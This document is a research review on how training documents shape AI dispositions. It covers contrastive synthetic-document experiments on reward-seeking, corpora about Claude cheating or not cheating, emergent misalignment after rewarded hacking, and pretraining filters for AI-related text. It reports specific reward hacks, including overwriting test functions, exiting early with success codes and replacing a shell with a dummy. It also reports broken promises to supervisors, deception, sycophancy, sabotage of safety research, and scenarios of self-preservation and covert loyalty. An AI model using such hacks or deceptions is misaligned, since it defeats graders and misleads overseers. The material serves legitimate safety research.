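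Extra training is a serious rival explanation because training a finished chat model on plain documents can undo some of its post-training. Salience matters because a model that has just been trained on thousands of articles about tests may attend more to tests, regardless of the claims in the articles.

If the effects simply add up, a few symbols show how the controls fit together. Let b be the original model's score, t the effect of more training on documents, s the effect of the topic, c the effect of the claim and c′ the effect of the opposite claim:

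- unrelated text: b + t
- same topic, no claim: b + t + s
- same topic, with the claim: b + t + s + c
- same topic, opposite claim: b + t + s − c′

Subtracting the last score from the one before it gives c + c′. This removes the effects of training and topic, and gives a larger difference to detect than c alone. Hu and colleagues used such opposite corpora to study reward hacking. But a difference of 20 points could come entirely from one corpus making the model worse, or entirely from the other making it better. To tell which, researchers also need the neutral corpus on the same topic. They should also test belief in both models, since a claim that fits what a model already expects of AIs is probably easier to insert than its opposite.

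Denials need the same check, because models trained on documents clearly labelled as fiction often still learn the contents as true, an effect known as negation neglect. If articles debunking the rumour increase cheating as much as articles spreading it, the wording alone may be responsible, or the model may have learned the rumour without the denial.

### Contrastive synthetic document finetuning

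Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI used the difference between opposite corpora to detect reward-seeking, a model's tendency to do what it believes its grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's outputs. Normally a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one behave alike, because the grader rewards what the developer wants.

Højmark and colleagues first tried to insert a belief about one authority at a time, but this failed. They had trained some models to please a known authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, and checked whether the method could identify that authority. They then trained one of these models on documents in which EU law required list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in Python. The model inferred that OpenAI's leadership must endorse EU law, and wrote comprehensions to please them. The researchers call this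 belief transfer.

They solved the problem by setting two authorities against each other. One copy of the model trains on documents in which the grader G prefers a feature f, such as comprehensions, and the developer D prefers the alternative, ¬f. A second copy trains on documents with the preferences swapped. If R is the rate at which a model's code has feature f, then

gap = logit R(G prefers f, D prefers ¬f) − logit R(G prefers ¬f, D prefers f)

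where logit R is log [R / (1 − R)]. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. The logit scale keeps the measure from flattening out when a rate is already close to 0% or 100%. Each authority's preference had about 4,600 documents and 10 million tokens, so each copy trained on about 20 million. The researchers also matched the tone, structure and variety of the documents for the two authorities.

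Both copies process the same topics and keywords, so those effects cancel. If the grader's preference shifts the logit by g toward the option it favors, and the developer's preference does the same by d, the gap between the copies is (g − d) − (d − g), or 2(g − d). A gap of zero could therefore mean that the model ignores both authorities or that it follows both equally.

In one test, the model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then finds that it needs the tool to finish its task. Højmark and colleagues ran this test on saved copies of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that used reinforcement learning to build capabilities, without safety training. A late copy broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task and that leaders want honesty. It did so 9% of the time when the documents said that the grader rewards honesty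 and that leaders want the task finished. For an early copy, the figures were 40% and 24%. On the logit scale, the gap between the two conditions was about 0.75 for the early copy and 4.2 for the late one.

The early copy's results also show why using a single corpus can be misleading. Both sets of documents lowered its rate of broken promises well below the original rate, probably because the repeated discussion of honesty made it more salient. Without the second corpus, researchers might have concluded that telling this model its grader rewards task completion makes it more honest.

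The method correctly identified the favoured authority of all three specially trained models on short Python tasks. It was also sensitive to reward hacking. The average shift towards the grader was 33 percentage points in the original open-weight model gpt-oss-120b and 86 in a version that Redwood Research had trained to cheat. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account by the same team, reports a much smaller change in a second model, which had taken up cheating less strongly.

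Swapping the preferences doesn't cancel every difference between the documents. If those about the grader are more persuasive than those about the developer, g will be too large in both copies. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that they can't exclude this. Their finding that reward-seeking grew during training is more reliable than any single gap, because they applied the same method to early and late copies, and gaps between authorities other than the grader changed comparatively little. This experiment used the documents to detect a disposition that the model already had, and the growth from the early to the late copies suggests that reinforcement learning is a source of it.

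### Faults to check for

Several faults can produce a false effect or hide a real one:

- **Repetition.** Højmark and Scheurer found 439,000 occurrences of the name "Sarah Chen" in their synthetic data. Counting names and stock phrases exposes the problem, and putting random names into the prompts reduces it.
- **Unintended demonstrations.** Documents meant to describe an incentive may also show an AI acting on it. A grading model can search for such passages before training.
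- **Recall without use.** The model answers direct questions about the claim correctly, but neither its reasoning nor its actions change in the behaviour test.
- **Recitation.** The model raises the inserted subject in unrelated conversations. One model trained on false trial results for Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, brought up the drug when asked about careers in healthcare policy.
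- **Leakage of test questions.** Højmark and Scheurer sometimes put prompts from their tests in front of the training documents, which improved recall. In a test of dispositions, this could tie the behaviour to those prompts. The warning sign is an effect that disappears when researchers reword the questions or use new scenarios.
- **Loss of capability.** Benchmark scores fall, or the model fails to end its answers and trails off into gibberish. Højmark and Scheurer saw this in 2% to 10% of responses from gpt-oss-120b and almost never in another model, Kimi K2.5. Discarding garbled answers can bias a comparison if one model produces more of them.
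- **A blurred sense of what is real.** Sutradhar and Roger found that ordinary SDF left scores on three benchmarks intact but damaged a small model's ability to tell real people, places and things from invented ones. Capability benchmarks alone would have missed this.
- **Spillover.** Beliefs that have nothing to do with the claim also change. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts* reports this in a model with 3 billion parameters, while one with 8 billion kept its unrelated beliefs more stable.
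- **Traces of the procedure.** Synthetic documents overuse words that express surprise, and Slocum and colleagues' models often revealed the inserted claim when asked whether they held any surprising beliefs. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that training on a narrow subject also leaves marks in a model's internal activations from which researchers can identify the subject.

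## Insertion experiments with documents about reward hacking

In January 2025, Hu and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on two sets of invented documents about Claude, the company's own model. In one set Claude cheats whenever it can, and in the other it never cheats. Both sets discuss reward hacking but contain no transcripts of it that a model could copy. Even so, most models hacked more often after training on the documents in which Claude cheats, and most hacked less often after training on the other set.

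### The two corpora

Hu and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write each corpus from a list of facts. Four facts in one list are direct opposites of four in the other:

| Subject | Anti-Reward Hacking corpus | Pro-Reward Hacking corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's main aim | Doing what the user intends | Getting as much reward as possible |
| Claude's conduct | Never hacks | Always hacks when it can |
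| Anthropic's training environments | Completely secure | Open to hacking |
| Most efficient way to earn reward | Following the user's intent | Hacking |

The Pro-Reward Hacking list had three more facts, which tie the pursuit of reward more closely to hacking. One is that a language model focused on maximizing reward will naturally drift towards hacking. The extra facts made this corpus larger, with 149.9 million tokens compared with 92.3 million. Each model trained on its corpus for three epochs (complete passes), for a total of roughly 450 million and 277 million tokens respectively. Words related to AI and reward hacking are about equally common in the two corpora, and much more common than in Wikipedia.

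The researchers trained base models of several sizes, from S to XL, and a base version of Haiku, a separate Anthropic model.

### Three tests for reward hacking

In every test, the prompt asked the model to reason in a scratchpad and assured it that nobody overseeing it could read the scratchpad.

The main test used tasks that another model had written to resemble everyday requests involving several files. Each request gave the model a reason to cut corners. In one, the user asked for a list of potential donors to a political campaign and said that only the number of names and their wealth would count. A model hacked this task if it padded the list with people who had no apparent interest in donating. One automated grader checked for the hack, and another checked the scratchpad for reasoning about how to maximize reward. A model can do one without the other. As Højmark and colleagues point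 out, it could skip difficult tests out of habit, without considering what earns reward.

The second test measured political sycophancy. A user described their background and politics, then asked the model to choose between two answers to a political question. The third tested for a rarer and more blatant hack. The model had to solve simple Python problems and could see the code that would grade its answers. That code had a flaw, described in its comments, that let the model's answer replace the test function with one that always passes.

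### Effects before ordinary post-training

Base models don't reliably answer requests, so Hu and colleagues began the prompt with a few example transcripts, all of them honest. On the main test, the two most capable models gave these results:

| | No added documents | Pro-Reward Hacking | Anti-Reward Hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| XL, reward hacking | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Haiku, reward hacking | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |
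| XL, reward-seeking reasoning | 0.5% | 7.3% | 2.2% |
| Haiku, reward-seeking reasoning | 0.1% | 4.5% | 0.3% |

Two smaller models were exceptions. The L model did not hack more after training on the Pro-Reward Hacking documents, and Hu and colleagues have no explanation for this. The S model did not hack less after training on the Anti-Reward Hacking documents, perhaps because 10% to 15% of its responses were off-task with or without document training. By contrast, the larger the model, the more the Pro-Reward Hacking documents increased its reward-seeking reasoning.

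To run the other tests, Hu and colleagues first trained the Haiku models with "formatting RL", reinforcement learning that rewards only the layout of an answer. This teaches a base model to respond in the right format with little other change to its behaviour. After this training, the model trained on Pro-Reward Hacking documents was more sycophantic and more deceptive than the baseline. The model trained on Anti-Reward Hacking documents was less sycophantic than the baseline but not less deceptive.

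Overwriting the Python tests was very rare in all three models. The Pro-Reward Hacking model tried it in 0.09% of cases, compared with 0.02% for the baseline and 0.01% for the Anti-Reward Hacking model. It was also the only model to succeed, in 0.03% of cases. Distinguishing rates this low requires many thousands of samples per model, so this result is weaker evidence than the others.

### What remained after post-training

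Hu and colleagues next replaced reinforcement learning for formatting with more realistic post-training. Some Haiku models went through supervised fine-tuning on conversations between a person and an assistant, and others went through reinforcement learning for helpful, honest and harmless answers, but none went through both.

The worst effects largely disappeared. Test overwriting fell to zero or a rate the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero. Deception returned to normal in every variant except a form of reinforcement learning labelled "Open Scratchpad", where the rate was 1.5%, compared with 0.1% without the documents.

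Some milder effects survived:

- **Reward hacking.** Models trained on Pro-Reward Hacking documents still hacked slightly more after every kind of post-training, though some of these differences may be noise. Anti-Reward Hacking documents still reduced hacking after reinforcement learning, but had no effect after supervised fine-tuning.
- **Reward-seeking reasoning.** Both corpora left it above a baseline close to zero, and the Pro-Reward Hacking corpus did so by more. After supervised fine-tuning, and after reinforcement learning with a hidden scratchpad, the effect was below 1%.
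- **Sycophancy.** The documents had no significant effect after fine-tuning on the company's production data. After every other variant, either one corpus still raised sycophancy or the other still lowered it, with no clear pattern as to which.

Hu and colleagues suggest that supervised fine-tuning erased more of the documents' effect than reinforcement learning did because it trains the model on answers from another source. Reinforcement learning trains the model on its own answers, which already reflect what it learned from the documents. Hu and colleagues expect that using both methods in sequence, as in a real product, would erase even more.

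In another test, the model had to answer political questions immediately, without a scratchpad. Pro-Reward Hacking documents still increased sycophancy after formatting RL and standard reinforcement learning, but not after supervised fine-tuning. The effect therefore doesn't always depend on the model first writing down what it remembers from the documents.

### Rewarding the hack later

In a small experiment described in the appendix, Hu and colleagues tested what happens when later training rewards hacking. They first gave their models supervised fine-tuning aimed only at helpfulness, after which all of the models showed little reward-seeking reasoning. They then turned the main test into a toy reinforcement learning environment, with a grader that accepted hacks as readily as honest solutions, as long as they technically met the request.

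Every model learned to hack more during reinforcement learning. Those trained on Pro-Reward Hacking documents also reasoned about reward far more often than the others, although this difference had been barely detectable beforehand. A developer who tested the models before reinforcement learning could easily have concluded that fine-tuning had removed the documents' influence.

In Berglund and colleagues' experiment with the German-speaking chatbot, only the model trained on the descriptions found the bonus. Here all the models discovered the hacks, and the documents most clearly affected how the models reasoned about reward. This matters if reasoning about reward carries over to new situations better than a habit of hacking does, but the toy experiment didn't test this.

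### What the paired corpora control for

The XL models trained on the two corpora ended up 5.6 percentage points apart in reward hacking. Both had trained further on short synthetic documents and had seen the vocabulary of reward hacking about equally often, so neither factor can easily explain the gap. Hu and colleagues also noticed that models trained on either corpus wrote fewer correct Python functions and scored lower in reinforcement learning, but this loss of capability can't easily explain the gap either. A weaker model might well cheat more because it can't solve the problem, but that wouldn't make one corpus raise hacking and the other lower it.

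How much each corpus contributed to the gap is less certain, because there was no neutral corpus on the same topic. The baseline figures come from models with no added documents. In the XL model, even the Anti-Reward Hacking corpus raised the rate of reward-seeking reasoning from 0.5% to 2.2%, probably because some of its documents present following the user's intent as the best way to maximize reward. The rate with the Pro-Reward Hacking corpus was therefore 6.8 percentage points higher than with no added documents, but only 5.1 points higher than with the Anti-Reward Hacking corpus.

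To check whether the larger corpus had an unfair advantage, Hu and colleagues tested the models at intermediate points. Most of the change in hacking came within the first 59 million tokens, well before a full pass through either corpus, which addresses the difference in size. The three extra facts are a more serious mismatch, which this test doesn't address. They connect reward-seeking with hacking, and nothing in the Anti-Reward Hacking corpus corresponds to them, so some of the gap in reward-seeking reasoning may come from those facts alone.

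It is also unclear which of the four paired facts caused the hacking. A model might hack because it has learned that Claude hacks and treats itself as Claude, or because it has learned that hacking is the best way to earn reward and seeks reward. Højmark and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by describing only preferences, and their late copy of o3 responded to such documents far more strongly than the early one. Facts about reward therefore seem to need a model that reinforcement learning has already trained to seek it. Hu and colleagues' base models had had no reinforcement learning, so the description of Claude's character looks like the likelier cause of their hacking. Testing each fact with a separate corpus would give much stronger evidence than this inference.

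Two features of the study limit what it implies about ordinary models. First, Slocum and colleagues typically needed only 1 to 5 million tokens to insert a fact, whereas Hu and colleagues trained each model on more than 50 times as much, all at the end of pretraining. Hu and colleagues chose this to make any effect easy to detect, and they name it as a key limitation. Second, the prompts invite corner-cutting and the criteria can be as loose as "overly complex or pretentious language", so even a well-behaved model will give some responses that count as hacking. The rates are useful for comparing models, but they don't estimate how often any of them would hack in normal use.

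Hu and colleagues ask readers to treat the work as preliminary, like results that a colleague shares at a lab meeting. As preliminary work, it gives good evidence that descriptions of an AI's conduct, in very large amounts, can push a base model's behavior in either direction. It gives much weaker evidence that such descriptions shape a finished assistant.

### Knowing a hack and being disposed to use it

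Documents can also teach a model how to hack without making it much more inclined to do so. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), also at Anthropic, used them for this purpose in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which studied what else a model learns when reinforcement learning rewards it for cheating on coding tasks. The experiment required the model to discover hacks, such as ending a program with a success code before any test has run. So one version explained the hacks in the prompt, and another inserted documents about them before reinforcement learning.

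MacDiarmid and colleagues diluted their synthetic documents far more than Hu and colleagues did. The documents made up 1% of the mix and the rest was ordinary pretraining text, according to Jose and Stastny (2026). Training on this mix did not raise the model's misalignment scores. The model went well beyond cheating on code, sabotaging safety research and reasoning about harmful goals, only after reinforcement learning had rewarded the hacks. *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny's paper, reports a separate experiment in which documents led a model to approve of reward hacking but did not stop it from becoming broadly misaligned once it learned to hack.

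Jose and Stastny explain that MacDiarmid and colleagues compared several corpora and dilutions, and chose this one partly because it caused little misalignment at the start. The result therefore doesn't show that documents about hacking are harmless by themselves. They also describe the corpus as one that associates reward hacking with misalignment. If it does, the documents may have influenced what the model later inferred about itself from being rewarded for hacks, even though they had no visible effect beforehand.

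A replication by the UK AI Security Institute measured knowledge and disposition separately. Golechha, Black and Bloom trained four open-weight models on about 70,000 documents describing three hacks, as reported in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. The trained models mentioned these hacks 25% to 30% of the time when asked general questions about reward hacking, compared with 0% to 7% for the original models. On coding tasks that could be hacked, with no hint in the prompt, the trained models hacked at a rate barely above zero, and the original models never did.

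During reinforcement learning, both sizes of Olmo, a family of models with public training data, reliably learned to hack with no description of the hacks in the prompt, but both sizes of OpenAI's gpt-oss did not. Misalignment was less consistent than in Anthropic's account. In two of the four models, Olmo 32B and gpt-oss-120b, it rose after training on the documents, before any reinforcement learning. But Golechha and colleagues did not mix the synthetic documents with other training data and had no control corpus, so the rise could come from heavy training on documents of any sort.

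Some models find hacks without documents. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained gpt-oss-120b and another open-weight model, Kimi K2.5, on a varied set of hackable coding environments. Both models found the hacks without being told about them. For example, gpt-oss-120b replaced the computer's command-line program with a dummy that always reports success. Claude, by contrast, reportedly had great difficulty finding hacks without documents or prompts. gpt-oss-120b therefore learned to hack without documents in these environments, although documents were not enough for it to learn in the British experiments. The effect of documents depends on the model and on how easily it can come across a hack by itself.

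Neither of these models became broadly misaligned, so the documents may do more than teach the hacks. Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that they might teach a model to think of "reward hacking" as a single trait associated with a malicious character. The model would then adopt that character when reinforcement learning rewards a hack, whereas a model that finds hacks unaided might learn only useful tricks. However, Anthropic and the UK institute also saw misalignment in models that had learned of the hacks from prompts rather than documents. Yudelson and Ivanov reply that a prompt describing reward hacking may evoke the same idea. The studies also differ in models and environments, so testing the suggestion would require running the same reinforcement learning on copies of one model trained with and without the documents.

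Demonstrations can also give a model a tendency that stays hidden until reinforcement learning rewards it. For *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) collected solutions to arithmetic puzzles from OpenAI's o4-mini, which sometimes cheated by rewriting the code that checks its answer. They kept every solution that passed the check, as developers commonly do, so about 1.2% of the 15,599 examples were hacks. Models fine-tuned on these examples had a hacking rate near zero when reinforcement learning began. In two of them, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, the rate then rose to between 80% and 90% during training. Neither model learned to hack when it went through reinforcement learning without the fine-tuning.

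That comparison changes two things at once, because the models without fine-tuning saw neither the hacks nor the thousands of honest examples. Khalifa and colleagues therefore varied the share of hacks while holding the number of examples at 2,000. In a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, hacking levelled off at about 19% when 5% of the examples were hacks, and at roughly 45% to 52% when the share was 10% or 20%. So the hacks themselves contributed, and the models may also have learned a particular method of cheating from them. The fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model cheated almost exclusively by disabling the check, as o4-mini sometimes had, while a smaller model that learned to hack from reinforcement learning alone changed the puzzle to fit its answer.

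### Documents with warnings attached

Any effect of documents about reward hacking might come from merely mentioning the subject, whatever the documents assert. A researcher tested this in an informal 2026 project using the UK institute's documents. The researcher had a model add warnings at the start and end of each document that its contents were false, then trained one copy of Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight Chinese model, on the original documents and another on the versions with warnings.

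Both copies mentioned the hacks far more often than the untrained model did. Mentioning a hack is therefore enough to teach a model that it exists, even when a warning surrounds the text. This effect, called negation neglect, also makes articles debunking a rumour awkward to use as a control.

The evidence about disposition is much weaker. The researcher ran reinforcement learning twice for each copy, and twice for a baseline that had trained on no documents. The baseline never learned to hack, but both copies did. How much they hacked varied from run to run, with no clear difference between original and negated documents. They mostly hard-coded the expected answers, though, which the documents hadn't taught. The baseline runs had also spent most of their training learning to keep their reasoning as short as the prompt required. The documents may have made the two copies better at following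 that instruction, which would have given them more time to find a cheat.

Misalignment before reinforcement learning was also hard to interpret. The untrained model scored 0.02 for misalignment. Two copies trained on the original documents with different random seeds scored 0.06 and 0.14, and two trained on the negated documents scored 0.15 and 0.07, so the scores varied more between seeds than between the original and negated documents. Copies trained on negated documents about a singer and about the renaming of Twitter scored only 0.04 and 0.03. This suggests that the subject of reward hacking probably matters, but one run on each topic isn't enough to establish that.

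Hu and colleagues' main result still holds. If mention alone drove their models' behaviour, two corpora with matching vocabulary should have pushed it the same way, but in the more capable models they pushed it in opposite directions. This may be because their Anti-Reward Hacking documents build the denial into the account itself, describing a Claude that never hacks and does what users intend, so the model learns a different picture of Claude's conduct. The negated documents keep the whole original account and add a label. Putting the same warnings around the Pro-Reward Hacking documents would be a more direct test. If that corpus still made models hack more, the description would have shaped their behaviour despite the warnings, and it would be a mistake to let such text through a filter because it condemns hacking.

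## Removing a category of text from pretraining

To remove a category of text from pretraining, researchers need a rule that picks it out from hundreds of millions of documents. The rule also determines which claim the experiment tests. Removing only stories about treacherous machines tests a claim about those stories. Removing everything about AI is more likely to catch all of them, but if the trait being studied then weakens, the cause could be the loss of the stories or of the news reports and research papers removed with them.

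### Building and checking the filter

The filter that takes the least computation is a blocklist, which flags any document containing certain words. A classifier, a model trained on labelled examples to judge whether a document belongs to the category, makes finer distinctions but takes more computation. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) combined the two to find biology text that might help someone make a weapon. About 92% of documents passed the blocklist, so the classifier had to check only the rest, which took less than 1% of the computation used to train the model.

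A filter's recall is the share of the target text that it catches, and its precision is the share of the caught text that belongs to the target. A causal experiment needs high recall above all, because the text a filter misses may be enough to produce the trait. Suppose text about AI makes up 1% of a corpus of 500 billion tokens. A filter with 99% recall would still leave 50 million tokens of it. Slocum and colleagues needed only 1 to 5 million tokens to insert a fact, although their documents all repeated one claim and their training run was short.

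Researchers should measure recall on real documents that played no part in building the filter. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, had no labelled documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so they tested their classifiers on documents written by a language model. A large model prompted with a description of the category performed best. But when they ran this classifier after a smaller one, a model trained on the filtered text did slightly better on weapons questions than one trained on all the text. They suspect that real pretraining documents differ too much from the invented ones.

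### Filling the gap

The replacement text can come from several places. Chen and colleagues started with more documents than they needed, so enough remained after filtering. Tice and colleagues drew replacements at random from the text that had passed their filter, so the model trained on some documents more than once. In one version of their corpus, O'Brien and colleagues used documents that matched the blocklist but passed the classifier, which kept the share of scientific text about the same.

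O'Brien and colleagues' method of choosing replacement documents matches the subject of the removed text most closely. But it would carry a risk in an experiment on dispositions, because documents near the edge of a category are the most likely to contain remnants of it. Random replacements avoid this risk but change the mix of subjects more.

### Editing one stretch of training

Nadkarni and colleagues avoided a full pretraining run by retraining from a saved checkpoint. They selected test questions on which the model showed the behaviour, matched those questions to documents in one stretch of the training text, and modified the documents before retraining. They used versions of OLMo 2 with 1 and 7 billion parameters because its training text and intermediate checkpoints are public.

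In one case study, Nadkarni and colleagues asked whether gender bias comes from the pronouns in documents about particular professions. Each test sentence mentions two professions and a pronoun. For example, a developer argues with a designer because "she" did not like the design, and the model has to identify who "she" is. The researchers selected sentence pairs that the model got right when the pronoun fitted the stereotype and wrong when it didn't. They then swapped the stereotyped pronouns for the opposite ones in documents that mentioned those professions, which changed less than 1% of the tokens. Models of both sizes retrained on the edited text showed less bias than copies retrained on the original text, for both stereotypically male and stereotypically female professions.

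Swapping pronouns barely changes a document's length, subject or style, so it isolates the suspected cause better than deleting the document would. However, the result for the larger model is based on only 29 sentence pairs for male stereotypes and 18 for female ones.

Nadkarni and colleagues also tried to stop models from learning facts. They took facts that OLMo 2 had first learned during a given stretch of training, such as which city is the capital of a country, and replaced every document in that stretch that mentioned both the city and the country. Accuracy on those facts fell, but it stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above the score for always giving the most common answer. To bring accuracy down to that baseline, they had to replace every document that mentioned either the city or the country. These made up 17% to 44% of the documents, while those that mentioned both made up at most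 5%.

Removing the documents that most obviously teach something doesn't always prevent a model from learning it. The model may have learned it from earlier text, or by connecting several documents that each contain only part of it. Filtering out documents that teach a disposition has the same problem.

Nadkarni and colleagues got different results even when they repeated a run on the same text from the same starting point. They attribute this to how training divides computation among processors, and they ran every version three or five times to allow for it.

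### Pretraining without text about AI

Tice and colleagues filtered text about AI out of a whole pretraining run. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens in pretraining and 50 billion in midtraining. Midtraining included a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions to familiarize the models with the format of the test.

The filter was a blocklist in which some terms were enough on their own to remove a document, including the names of fictional machines such as HAL 9000, the names of AI companies, and technical terms such as "transformer". Ambiguous words counted only in combination. For instance, the filter removed a document that mentioned a robot if it also contained a word such as "kills" or "dangerous". The blocklist flagged 9.30% of the pretraining text and 7.88% of the midtraining text. After random replacement, the filtered pretraining corpus had 453.5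 billion distinct tokens, and the other 46.5 billion were repeats.

To develop the blocklist, Tice and colleagues labelled 529 documents, of which 230 showed AIs or other intelligent non-human beings in conflict with people. They aimed to catch all 230 while flagging less than 10% of the corpus. Because they designed the list around these documents, catching them all is only weak evidence that it would catch new ones. Even if the 230 had been a fresh random sample, catching them all would be consistent with missing up to 1.3% of such text.

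Precision was low by design. Most of the flagged documents mentioned an intelligent entity along with something negative, but many were about science, software or military matters. One was a podcast transcript that combined an advertisement for a professional networking course with speculation about war between humans and another intelligent species. The experiment therefore tests the effect of text about AI in general, along with much other material, rather than science fiction in particular.

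Tice and colleagues also ran two insertion experiments on the unfiltered corpus. In one, they added documents in which an AI facing a high-stakes decision makes a misaligned choice, such as deceiving its developers or securing its own survival. In the other, they added documents in which the AI faces similar decisions and chooses well. Both sets included research papers, news articles, textbook chapters and science fiction, and often explained why the AI had rejected the alternative. Each set made up about 1% of the training text, with 5 billion tokens in pretraining and 500 million in midtraining.

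The test had 4,174 questions, each a short scenario with one aligned and one misaligned option. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or secretly to the model's own. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 2,671 of the questions from articles, essays and podcasts about AI safety, and the other 1,503 from a textbook. The inserted documents were based on the article questions, with an average of about 2,800 documents of each type per question. None were based on the textbook questions, so those questions could test whether an effect carried over to new scenarios.

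### Results for the base models

These are the rates at which the base models chose the misaligned option, averaged over four wordings of the prompt and both orders of the answers:

| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered, misalignment documents added | 51% | 40% |
| Unfiltered, alignment documents added | 9% | 6% |
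| Filtered, alignment documents added | 4% | 4% |

Filtering lowered the rate of misaligned choices by 14 percentage points on the article questions and 18 on the textbook questions. This is evidence that the removed text contributed to those choices, provided that nothing else the filter changed explains the difference. Under the same condition, Pearl's lower bound on the probability of necessity implies that at least 31% of the unfiltered model's misaligned choices on the article questions, and at least 45% on the textbook questions, would not have happened without the removed text.

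The filtered model still made many misaligned choices, so the results don't show that text about AI is necessary for them. Some of the relevant text may have escaped the blocklist, or stories about people may have had a similar influence. The misaligned options were also written to be appealing, since each would help an AI achieve almost any goal. A model that guessed at random would choose the misaligned option half the time, so some of the filtered model's misaligned choices may reflect confusion more than any disposition.

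Adding misalignment documents had a much weaker effect than their number might suggest. The rate rose by 6 points on the article questions, even though the model had trained on thousands of documents that closely matched them, and hardly changed on the textbook questions. This many documents, spread across all of training, were not enough to strengthen a general disposition. When Tice and colleagues added them only near the end of training, however, the rate rose on both sets of questions.

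The removal and insertion results are compatible. The unfiltered corpus already contained a large amount of text about AI, so the insertion measured the effect of adding more. To measure the effect of misalignment documents on a model trained on little else about AI, researchers would have to add them to the filtered corpus. The insertion also added fewer tokens than the filter removed from pretraining (5 billion compared with more than 46 billion), though much of the removed text had little to do with misaligned AI.

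The alignment documents had by far the largest effect, and it carried over to the textbook questions. The two sets of documents had matching scenarios and formats, so the difference between the resulting models must come largely from what the AIs in the documents do. That difference was 42 points on the article questions and 34 on the textbook questions. As in Hu and colleagues' experiment, there was no neutral set, so it is unclear how much each set contributed. If training on any documents about high-stakes decisions improves a model's choices, that benefit could have hidden part of the harm from the misalignment documents, and the harm could be greater than the 6 points measured.

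Tice and colleagues also compared different kinds of positive text by adding them to the midtraining of filtered models. One kind was public-domain novels rewritten to include a good AI, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* in which the hero has a loyal AI companion. These stories worked much less well than the alignment documents. Tice and colleagues suggest that many of the tokens in fiction describe plot and scenery, and that the alignment documents may have worked mainly because they resembled the test. Kutasov and colleagues reduced misbehaviour with stories, but they used a different model and wrote the stories around Claude's constitution. Neither their result nor the success of the alignment documents shows where the misaligned choices came from.

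### Combining removal and insertion

The model trained on filtered text with alignment documents completes a two-by-two design, which varies whether the training data includes natural text about AI and whether it includes the alignment documents. Without the alignment documents, filtering lowered the misaligned rate by 14 points on the article questions and 18 on the textbook questions. With them, filtering lowered it by only 5 and 2 points.

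The effect of filtering may have been smaller with the alignment documents present only because a rate of 9% can't fall by 14 points. The smaller effect therefore doesn't show that the alignment documents made the natural text mostly harmless. The log-odds scale partly corrects for this limit. On that scale, when the alignment documents were present, the effect of filtering grew from 0.59 to 0.84 on the article questions but shrank from 0.86 to 0.41 on the textbook questions. Because the effect changed in opposite directions on the two sets of questions, there is no good evidence of an interaction between filtering and the alignment documents.

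Tice and colleagues conclude that filtering adds too little to justify its complexity and the loss of useful text. That is reasonable advice for a developer who wants a better-behaved model. But the filtered model without added documents is more useful for finding out where the behaviour came from, because only it shows what happens when most of the suspected source is missing.

These numbers all come from one training run per corpus. Tice and colleagues report standard errors of about one or two points, but these measure how much the answers vary with the wording of the prompt, not how much a second model trained on the same text would differ. They cite research suggesting that training is fairly stable across seeds, and the effect of filtering is large compared with the reported errors. Finding the effect on both sets of questions adds limited support because the same two models answered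 both. Repeating just the filtered and unfiltered runs would strengthen the causal claim more than adding another set of questions.

### Why knowledge is easier to remove

The evidence that filtering can remove knowledge is much stronger. O'Brien and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on text filtered for hazardous biology. On a test that scored each possible answer separately, the filtered models did about as well as chance, with no visible loss of unrelated abilities. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens about the removed subject. That is more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models could resist when the knowledge had been suppressed after pretraining. This resistance is further evidence that the filter worked, because a model that had only learned to suppress the knowledge should recover it quickly.

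Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, also describe filtering as more resistant to fine-tuning than later unlearning. They increased the resistance further by suppressing the unwanted knowledge during pretraining. Chen and colleagues found a smaller effect. Their filter lowered accuracy on questions about weapons from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so the filter removed about a third of the performance above chance. They mention filtering against misalignment only as a possibility for future work.

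O'Brien and colleagues also tried inserting documents containing false biology. This gave no convincing improvement over filtering, and it often raised the models' scores on the hazardous questions. Tice and colleagues, by contrast, found that inserting documents reduced misaligned choices much more than removing documents did.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because precise scientific knowledge comes from a small set of documents, so a filter can remove nearly all of its sources. A propensity, their word for what this report calls a disposition, doesn't require precise knowledge. A model can learn what deception is from novels, court reports or playground stories, and no practical filter could remove all of these.

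Removing examples of bad behaviour from pretraining can make a disposition harder to correct later. According to *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), base models trained on more toxic text were more toxic. But when the researchers adjusted the models' internal activations to steer them away from toxicity, the models trained on more toxic text became less toxic than the others. Toxicity was also easier to detect in those models' activations, which may have made the steering more effective.

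## What else changes when text is removed

Tice and colleagues found that a model pretrained without text about AI made fewer misaligned choices. But besides unfavourable stories about AI, their filter removed general information about AI and articles on neighbouring subjects. The filtered model also trained on some of the remaining text twice. Any of these other differences could have affected the result, so researchers need a way to rule each of them out.

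### Topic and stance

The blocklist filtered documents partly by topic and partly by their attitude towards AI. Its 221 unambiguous terms removed a document regardless of attitude, while its 128 ambiguous terms counted only alongside one of 336 mostly negative words. So the filter would remove an admiring report about OpenAI but could keep a story about a kindly robot.

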